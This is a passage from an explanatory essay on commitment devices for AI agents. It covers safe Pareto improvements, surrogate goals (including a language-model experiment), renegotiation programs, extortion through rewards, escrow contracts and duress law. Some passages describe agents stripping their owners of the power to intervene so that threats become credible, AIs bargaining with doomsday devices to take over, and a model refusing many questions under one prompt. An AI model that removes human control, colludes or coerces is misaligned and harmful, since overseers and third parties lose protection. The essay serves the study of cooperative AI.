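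Two agents that meet often could reduce the waste by adjusting their ideas of fairness. But if others know that an agent lowers its expectations after enough refusals, they have a reason to keep refusing.

Random refusal also requires the responder to know what the proposer will do after a refusal. Yudkowsky warns that a buyer who gets only half the paperclips it wanted, but at an unfairly low price, can buy the other half next door on the same terms. Similarly, a proposer that demands 70 and can try a second responder if the first refuses will average about 64, even if each responder refuses 29% of the time. The responders would have to refuse more often to bring the proposer's average gain below 50.

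These policies don't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises his idea and gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

### Safe Pareto improvements

All three policies risk leaving both sides with a bad outcome. A safe Pareto improvement makes some of these outcomes less bad without requiring the agents to agree on a fair split. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert:

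| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand it, they go to war. They could also leave their armies at home. Two demands would then lead to a harmless outcome worth 1 to each, and the other payoffs would stay the same. But a country with an army can invade one without, gaining 5 while its victim loses 5, so both representatives will choose to have armies.

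The countries can avoid the war as follows:

1. Both tell their representatives to leave the armies at home. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one.
2. They also tell them to treat two conflicting demands as if they were worth −3 to each side, for example by cutting their pay accordingly.
3. The representatives now face the same choices with the same payoffs as in the table, so they should make the same decisions.
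4. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Otherwise, nothing changes.

Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the change would prevent a war in one case out of 16. It would prevent more wars if the representatives were more aggressive.

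Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and the scale of the payoffs. The scheme would fail if the representatives discovered that conflicting demands were harmless and cared about this, because they would then have less reason to avoid making such demands.

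It also requires each country to trust the other's instructions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on promises whose breach the other side can observe. One such promise is disarmament, in which a player gives up certain actions.

### Why not simply agree on a split?

In Chicken, each player may expect to dare while the other swerves. No fixed agreement can then look better to both players, and each has a reason to claim this expectation even if it doesn't hold it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid the problem by having the players write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper. A binding contract then determines what they actually do:

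| What the players write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option that player 2 would never choose by itself, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 takes this option and player 1 pays it 3.

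The contract moves every payoff halfway towards 5. This keeps the differences between payoffs in proportion, so the players should choose as they would have without it. To keep those proportions, the contract can't remove collisions completely. If both players write "dare", a lottery makes them collide with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. Always making them swerve would make daring safer and might change how they play.

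Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often and increased the gains. Even a commitment to burn money can help, because it can cancel one player's share of a gain that would otherwise have changed the game's structure.

### Surrogate goals

A single agent can also protect itself by adopting a surrogate goal, an idea that Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.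 If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the new threat, because both threats cost her the same and work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertisements. But if Alice hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, the agent might then refuse a threat it should have given in to.

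In the outage example, B could give its agent a surrogate goal by making it fear A burning 1 unit as much as it fears the outage. If B pays half the time, it then loses 4.5 on average instead of 9.5, but A gains as much as before. The surrogate goal protects B from the threatened harm without making extortion less profitable. The threatener therefore has no reason to oppose it, which is its advantage over never giving in.

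### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

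The researchers wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They compared a simple prompt, fine-tuning (further training on examples), and splitting the task into three prompts. They also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had started treating burning money as a problem in general.

| Method | How it works | Match with original responses | Change in decisions without threats |
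|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Explains the surrogate goal and asks the model to adopt it | Worst by a wide margin | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on the desired responses | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, then asks for a response | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

With the simple prompt, the change exceeded 10% when the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The researchers thought a change this large would be unacceptable in most situations. A fourth method, which fine-tuned a model for the translation step, also did better than the simple prompt.

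In the three-step method, the model making the decision sees only the translated threat, so it can't reason that burning money does no real harm. If there is no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text. The method had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability, but the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, mainly because the model refused to answer more questions.

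The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from the Claude 3 era, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers changed the prompts to get more varied responses and told the models to ignore pointless threats. The experiment therefore shows that models can treat two kinds of threat alike, but it doesn't show how they would respond without such prompts. It also didn't include an agent that made the threats, so we don't know whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and direct its threats at it.

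A model also had only two choices, to give in or refuse. A real business might respond to negative advertisements with a positive campaign, but there is no obvious equivalent response to someone burning money.

### Renegotiation programs

Agents can also reduce the damage when two sets of demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, construct programs that renegotiate in such cases. A simple version works like this:

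1. Check whether the other agent's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, bargain in the original way.
2. If it does, still begin by bargaining in the original way.
3. If the demands clash, propose one or more outcomes that are better for both, and accept one if the other program has proposed it too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%. Under their original programs, one of them would trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device.

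*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al., 2024) explains why each agent would want such a program. Suppose two countries are dividing land worth 100, and each will lose 50 in a war if they can't agree. They could replace the war with an outcome that gives both 0, such as leaving the land unused, and otherwise bargain as before. The replacement makes no difference if they reach a deal, and leaves each country 50 better off if they don't.

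In the full version, each program submits a set of replacement outcomes it would accept, and the final outcome comes from the overlap between the two sets. Each country can safely add the outcomes that give the other exactly 0 and itself 0 or more. The two sets then overlap at 0 for both, even if the countries agree on nothing else. If a country also offered outcomes that gave the other more than 0, the other could hold out for those.

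Each agent is therefore guaranteed at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient deal, a floor called the Pareto meet minimum. In this example, a country gets at least as much as it would by giving up all the land. This guarantee prevents mutual destruction if both sides would rather give in than be destroyed, but it is far below the 50 each would get from an even split. The method can't guarantee more, because a country may expect the other to offer it everything as a replacement for war, which leaves it no reason to propose a more equal deal.

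The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, can verify each other's programs and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that neither will bargain more aggressively because the other is willing to renegotiate. Even then, it shows only that an agent loses nothing by adding these outcomes, so an indifferent agent might not add them. The proof doesn't cover races in which one agent sees the other's commitment before choosing its own.

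### Open objections

Agents may disagree about which improvement to use. Macé and colleagues give the example of two sides that could replace a war with a lottery. One might accept only a lottery that reflects each side's chance of winning the war, while the other insists on equal chances. If neither gives way, they fight. Renegotiation programs solve this problem only in part, by guaranteeing each side at least the floor.

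Oesterheld has raised a related problem. An improvement may be better for everyone than the agents' default strategies, but this doesn't prove an agent should choose it over every other available strategy.

Making conflict less harmful could also encourage higher demands. In the earlier game, each agent either commits to demanding 60 units or waits. When a clash leaves both with nothing, each commits 20% of the time in equilibrium and averages 48 units. If a clash instead gave each agent 30 units, each would commit 50% of the time in equilibrium. They would clash in 25% of cases instead of 4%, and their average would fall to 45. If they still committed only 20% of the time, their average would rise to 49.2.

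An agent may therefore refuse to take part in an improvement unless the other agent can show that it hasn't raised its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two tests for this and has not settled which one agents would need to pass. The first is whether an agent would make the same demands if the other agent refused to take part. The second is whether its demands depend on what it expects the other agent to do.

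The Center suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands will care about threats against that goal, so it will have a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, it may ask for too much because it expects the threats to be harmless.

An early commitment could also rule out these improvements by accident. The Center expects advanced AIs to use them by default but isn't confident that they will, and it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them. In its example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human, but they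 would have to word this exception carefully so that the AI couldn't use it to justify other changes to its values.

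## Whether a commitment device can permit promises and block threats

Refusing threats, closing a channel and adopting a surrogate goal are all defenses that the target has to carry out itself. It would be simpler if commitment devices enforced only promises. Agents could then bind themselves to pay for a delivery but not to cause an outage. To build such a device, a designer needs a rule for separating promises from threats that a program can apply.

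### Drawing the line

Suppose a seller has costs of 40 and binds itself to ship an item if and only if the buyer pays at least 60. This commitment, which can be a single line of code, is both a promise to ship at 60 and a reserve price. The reserve price works as a threat to walk away from an offer of 59, even though the seller would profit from accepting it.

A designer could separate promises from threats by enforcing only what an agent must do if the other side complies. The seller would have to ship for 60 but could still accept 59. This would be enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is credible without a device. But the program would also need a definition of a benefit. "If you don't pay, I will cause an outage" has the same form as "if you deliver, I will pay", and differs only in that the action harms the other side instead of helping it.

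Whether an action harms someone depends on what we compare it with. Suppose A hosts B's website for 50 a month and says it will stop unless B pays 80. Stopping would leave B worse off than last month, but no worse off than if A had never existed. If A had agreed to charge 50 for the whole year, it would also be withholding a service it owes B. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him.

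A device that used the present as its baseline would be easy to exploit. A could cause an outage by ordinary means, then use the device to promise to end it for a payment of 9. The promise would be genuine, and B might be glad to be able to rely on it.

### Extortion with a reward

The easiest rule to check would avoid the question of harm by letting agents bind themselves only to pay money. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, show that this would not prevent extortion. In their main example, two players move at the same time, and player 1's payoff comes first:

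| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Player 1 plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Player 1 prefers Bottom and player 2 prefers Right, whatever the other does, so each gets 10. An outsider then commits to pay player 2 a reward of 3 for playing Left unless player 1 pays the outsider a fee of 2. If player 1 refuses, the reward makes Left the better move for player 2, and player 1 gets 6. Player 1 therefore pays the fee and keeps 8.

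The outsider gains 2, though it could have demanded almost 4, and never has to pay the reward. Player 1 would have had 10 without the outsider, so this is extortion, even though the outsider has only committed to giving money away.

Ramírez and colleagues leave counteroffers for later work, but one would help player 1 in this example. Player 1 could promise player 2 slightly more than 1 for playing Right. Player 2 would then turn down the reward for Left, and player 1 would keep almost 9. The outsider could respond by raising the reward to 6, which adds no cost if it never expects to pay, and player 1 would then have to offer more than 4 to counter it.

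If players' payoffs are ranked at random, 56.25% of games with two players and two moves each are open to this kind of extortion. These are the games that have a single equilibrium in pure strategies and in it at least one player gets its best possible outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not among them, because a reward for cooperating could only help the other player. Games in which both players already get their best outcome are the most exposed, since the outsider can target either. The percentage counts possible games, so it is weak evidence of how often real agents would face the problem.

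In about 17% of games, the outsider can even extort a player by threatening to reward that player. Ramírez and colleagues change player 2's payoffs in the example so that player 2 prefers Left when player 1 plays Top. The outsider then demands 2 from player 1 and threatens that, if player 1 refuses, it will pay player 1 3 for playing Top. With the reward, player 1 would want to play Top whatever player 2 did, so player 2 would play Left, leaving player 1 with 7, including the reward. Player 1 is better off paying the 2 and keeping 8.

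A right to refuse money would stop this second scheme if player 1 could refuse publicly and irrevocably before the game. It would not stop the first, because player 2 would gladly accept the reward. A designer could instead ban any payment to one agent that depends on whether another agent has paid the author of the contract. But an auction has the same structure. A patent owner may sell an exclusive licence to one firm unless its rival pays more, and the rival may pay mainly to stop the other firm from getting the licence.

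The results assume that the players know each other's payoffs, care only about their own, and expect each other to act rationally. If an agent refused out of resentment in the first example, the outsider would lose 3.

### Promises that tie the promiser's own hands

Binding promises can also reduce the total gain when nobody is trying to extort anyone. In the model in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), players first make binding promises to pay each other, depending on how everyone plays, and then play the game. The outcome can be inefficient even though players know all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write or enforce, conditions under which many economists would expect efficiency.

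In one example, two players can each spend 5 on a unit of something they both use. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contribute and each gets 2. But if player 2 has made this promise, player 1 can do better by instead promising player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution either player makes. Player 1 then doesn't contribute, because it would have to pay player 2 for doing so. Player 2 still contributes, because the payment slightly more than covers its loss from contributing alone. Player 1 gets almost 3 and player 2 gets just over 0, so their total falls from 4 to 3.

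In Jackson and Wilkie's two-player case, an equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives each player at least what that player could get by being the only one able to make promises. Here, each player could get almost 3 by making promises alone, but no outcome gives both players 3. The players end up choosing their promises at random, and the result is inefficient.

Promises can destroy a good equilibrium that existed without them, but in other games they help. If two players can coordinate on an outcome worth 2 to each or one worth 1 to each, for example, promises leave only the better equilibrium. The results are also more favourable with three or more players. With two players, taking turns may help, since *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more of a certain type of efficiency when players make their binding offers alternately instead of simultaneously.

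Player 1's promise to pay for its own contribution is a commitment not to contribute. An agent could make a threat the same way. In the server outage example, suppose A promises to pay a third party 2 if B refuses to hand over 9 and A then does not cause the outage. If B refused, A would rather cause the outage, which costs it 1, than pay 2, so B gives in. A has only promised to pay money, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet.

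A designer could block this trick by letting each agent pay another only for the other's own actions. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier models, which allowed only payments of roughly this kind, did reach efficient outcomes. The designer could also require every payment to go to the agent that the commitment is meant to influence, and let that agent waive it. B would waive any payment that gave A a reason to attack. But neither rule stops the extortionist who offers a reward, because the extortionist pays player 2 for player 2's own move, and player 2 wants to keep the money.

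### Two escrow contracts

A designer can build each transaction so that nobody gains from making threats within it, rather than classify commitments. The details of the contract matter. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow contracts that both hold a buyer's payment until delivery, but only one is resilient, which means that commitments by the buyer and seller don't change its outcome.

The contract that fails, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. In a slightly simplified version, it works like this:

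1. The seller publishes a hash of the file and puts down a deposit.
2. The buyer puts down the price and an equal deposit.
3. The seller submits either the right file or a wrong one.
4. The buyer accepts it or disputes it. After a dispute, the contract checks the file against the hash, and the party in the wrong loses its deposit.

Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 30. Ignoring what the file is worth to the seller, the payoffs are:

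| What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Right file, buyer accepts | 60 | 40 |
| Right file, buyer disputes | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong file, buyer accepts | 60 | −60 |
| Wrong file, buyer disputes | −30 | 0 |

Without commitments, the seller sends the right file and the buyer accepts it. But the seller can commit first to sending a wrong file unless the buyer binds itself to dispute the right one. The buyer gets 0 if it refuses and 10 if it complies, so it falsely disputes the right file and loses its deposit.

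The seller gains nothing from this, because it gets 60 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach therefore have to assume that agents are "weakly malicious", meaning they harm others when it costs them nothing. A competitor of the buyer might also pay the seller to do it. With these numbers, a deposit of more than 40 would make the buyer prefer to defy the seller. But in the full version of the contract, the seller can also submit garbage, and the attack then works with any deposit.

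In Schwartzbach's resilient contract, the buyer deposits the price and the seller delivers outside the blockchain. The contract doesn't check the goods automatically. If the buyer disputes the delivery, it must add a deposit. The seller can then either give up, or add a matching deposit and ask an oracle to decide who is honest. The winner gets its own deposit back, plus the price, and the loser gets nothing.

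Suppose the price and the deposits are each 60 and the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. If the buyer falsely disputes a good delivery, an honest seller has a 90% chance of getting its 60 and a 10% chance of losing 60. The dispute lowers the seller's average payoff from 60 to 48, so the seller has no reason to provoke one. Landis and Schwartzbach add that the seller's threat also stops working on the buyer under the conditions the contract sets on deposits and error rates.

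A false dispute costs the seller nothing under the first contract but puts its money at risk under the second. The seller's incentive comes from the oracle's mistakes, because with a perfect oracle the seller would again get 60 either way. A designer who wants a more accurate oracle could keep the incentive by charging both sides a fee for every dispute.

Both contracts are safe if only one party can make commitments. The attack on the first contract requires the seller to have proof that the buyer has bound itself to complain.

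### Contracts with an exit price

A device can also make commitments less rigid. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts that either side can leave at any time by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The size of the penalty determines how binding the contract is, from not at all when the penalty is zero to fully binding when it is very high.

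In one example, a customer wants a task done and a supplier can do it, but each may soon receive a better offer from someone else. The customer's best outside price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the supplier's anywhere from 0 to 110. If they wait for these offers, the customer will pay 50 on average and the supplier will earn 55. A fully binding contract can't make both better off than waiting, because the supplier would want at least 55 and the customer would pay at most 50.

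Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and that the customer can leave by paying a penalty of 30 and the supplier by paying 20. The supplier has to decide first. The customer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, because that price plus the penalty is less than 52.5. The supplier leaves only if it receives an offer above about 87. Any offer above 72.5 would cover its penalty, but if it stays, the customer might leave and pay it 30. On average, the customer now pays about 46 and the supplier earns about 62, so both are better off than if they had waited.

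Letting an agent back out for a penalty also weakens its threats, but how much depends on what the agent would lose by carrying them out. In the coin game, agent 1 would accept any finite penalty to avoid its own annihilation, so agent 2 can keep the coin, knowing that agent 1 will back out. In the server outage example, A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, so it would do so if the penalty were 2. The threat would be empty only if the penalty were below 1.

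Ordinary promises need much higher penalties than cheap threats do. A buyer that has received goods and owes 60 will break its promise to pay if the penalty is less than 60. An ultimatum demanding 90 of 100 units needs a penalty somewhere in between. If the agents would otherwise split the units evenly, the proposer will back down after a refusal unless the penalty is at least 50. Setting a single low penalty for breaking any commitment would therefore remove many ultimatums and the threats that are expensive to carry out. But as that penalty was lowered, most promises to pay would become worthless before the cheapest threats disappeared.

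The designer could instead let the exit price depend on what each side has already done. Either side could leave cheaply before delivery, but the buyer would have to pay in full after it. This works for a sale with clear stages, though the program again needs reliable information about what has happened.

### Duress

Courts deal with the same problem after the fact. In American contract law, a victim can usually cancel an agreement if the other side obtained it by an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. The threat can be economic as well as violent. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier of radar parts stopped deliveries to demand a higher price. Loral agreed because it had a deadline to meet for the US Navy and could not find another supplier in time. New York's highest court later let Loral recover the price increase.

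The supplier already had a contract to deliver the parts at the old price. If it had only asked a high price for a new order, Loral would probably have had no claim. So the legal baseline comes largely from existing rights and duties. A judge can look these up and hear evidence about them, but a program that only moves money can't.

The duress rule can also discourage threats, because a promise obtained by a threat is worth little to the threatener if a court would cancel it. A self-executing contract weakens this protection by making the promise almost as valuable as immediate payment. Suppose B, under threat, locks 9 units in a contract that will pay A next week. A court may declare the agreement void, but the contract will still pay unless someone can stop it. B then has to identify A, establish that a court can reach it, and recover the money from A or its owner.

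The designer could add a waiting period during which an arbitrator may freeze the payment. Victims would have time to complain, but a buyer could also receive the goods, falsely claim duress and refuse to drop the claim without a discount. That would bring back the hold-up problem that made the sellers in Yao and colleagues' paper stop investing. Requiring a deposit from anyone who complains would discourage false claims but shut out victims who have no money left. AI arbitrators might make hearings cheap and fast enough to keep the waiting period short, provided both sides trust them and nobody can bribe or threaten them.

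Such a procedure can handle only payments that pass through the device. If A has armed a program that will cause an outage unless B pays, cancelling B's payment without disarming the program may leave B worse off.

### What to build, and in what order

Most proposals for commitment devices for AI agents acknowledge that the devices can be used for threats as well as promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) lists four abilities that support cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It calls for research to develop these abilities, but warns that agents could also use them to coerce others or to collude against outsiders.

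*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) includes commitment devices among the shared systems that agents may need. It also proposes ways to link an agent's actions to a person or organisation, and to undo harmful actions. Both would help a victim of duress. But trading partners will be less willing to rely on an agent's payments if they can easily be undone, so the power to undo needs clear limits.

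Another approach is to restrict the agents instead of the devices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, regards an assistant as misaligned if it favours its user too much at society's expense. By this standard, an assistant should refuse to extort a stranger even if its user asks it to. An agent could take context into account better than a fixed rule in a contract, but this approach doesn't protect against someone who builds an agent for extortion.

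*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) discusses how greater powers of commitment could make threats more effective. It also points to an incentive to remove human intervention. If A's owner can cancel the outage, B may refuse to pay and hope that the owner steps in. A can make its threat more credible by taking this power away from its owner. A buyer's agent's promise to pay is also more credible if its owner can't stop the payment. A law that required human control over every commitment would weaken both threats and promises, and would give an advantage to agents that evaded it.

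The Center on Long-Term Risk has called on developers to advance cooperative commitments first. This order could matter for matching withdrawal clauses as well as surrogate goals, because agents that already use such clauses would gain less from racing to make firm demands.

Supporters of selective development apply this thinking to coordination tools more widely, including automated negotiators, arbitrators and confidential monitoring. They expect some versions to do more good than harm, for example by helping AI developers agree to slow down together. But confidential tools could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. A cautious approach would start with low-stakes disputes, where mistakes would do little harm. There is still no convincing analysis of which designs would help defenders more than attackers.

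Selective development is also limited by the devices that already exist. Anyone can write a threat into an ordinary smart contract, so a threatener has no reason to use a device that blocks threats. Trading partners can insist on a restricted device by refusing to deal through any other, but the target of a threat can't choose which device the threatener uses. A promises-only device could therefore make trade safer for its users but do little for agents threatened through another system.
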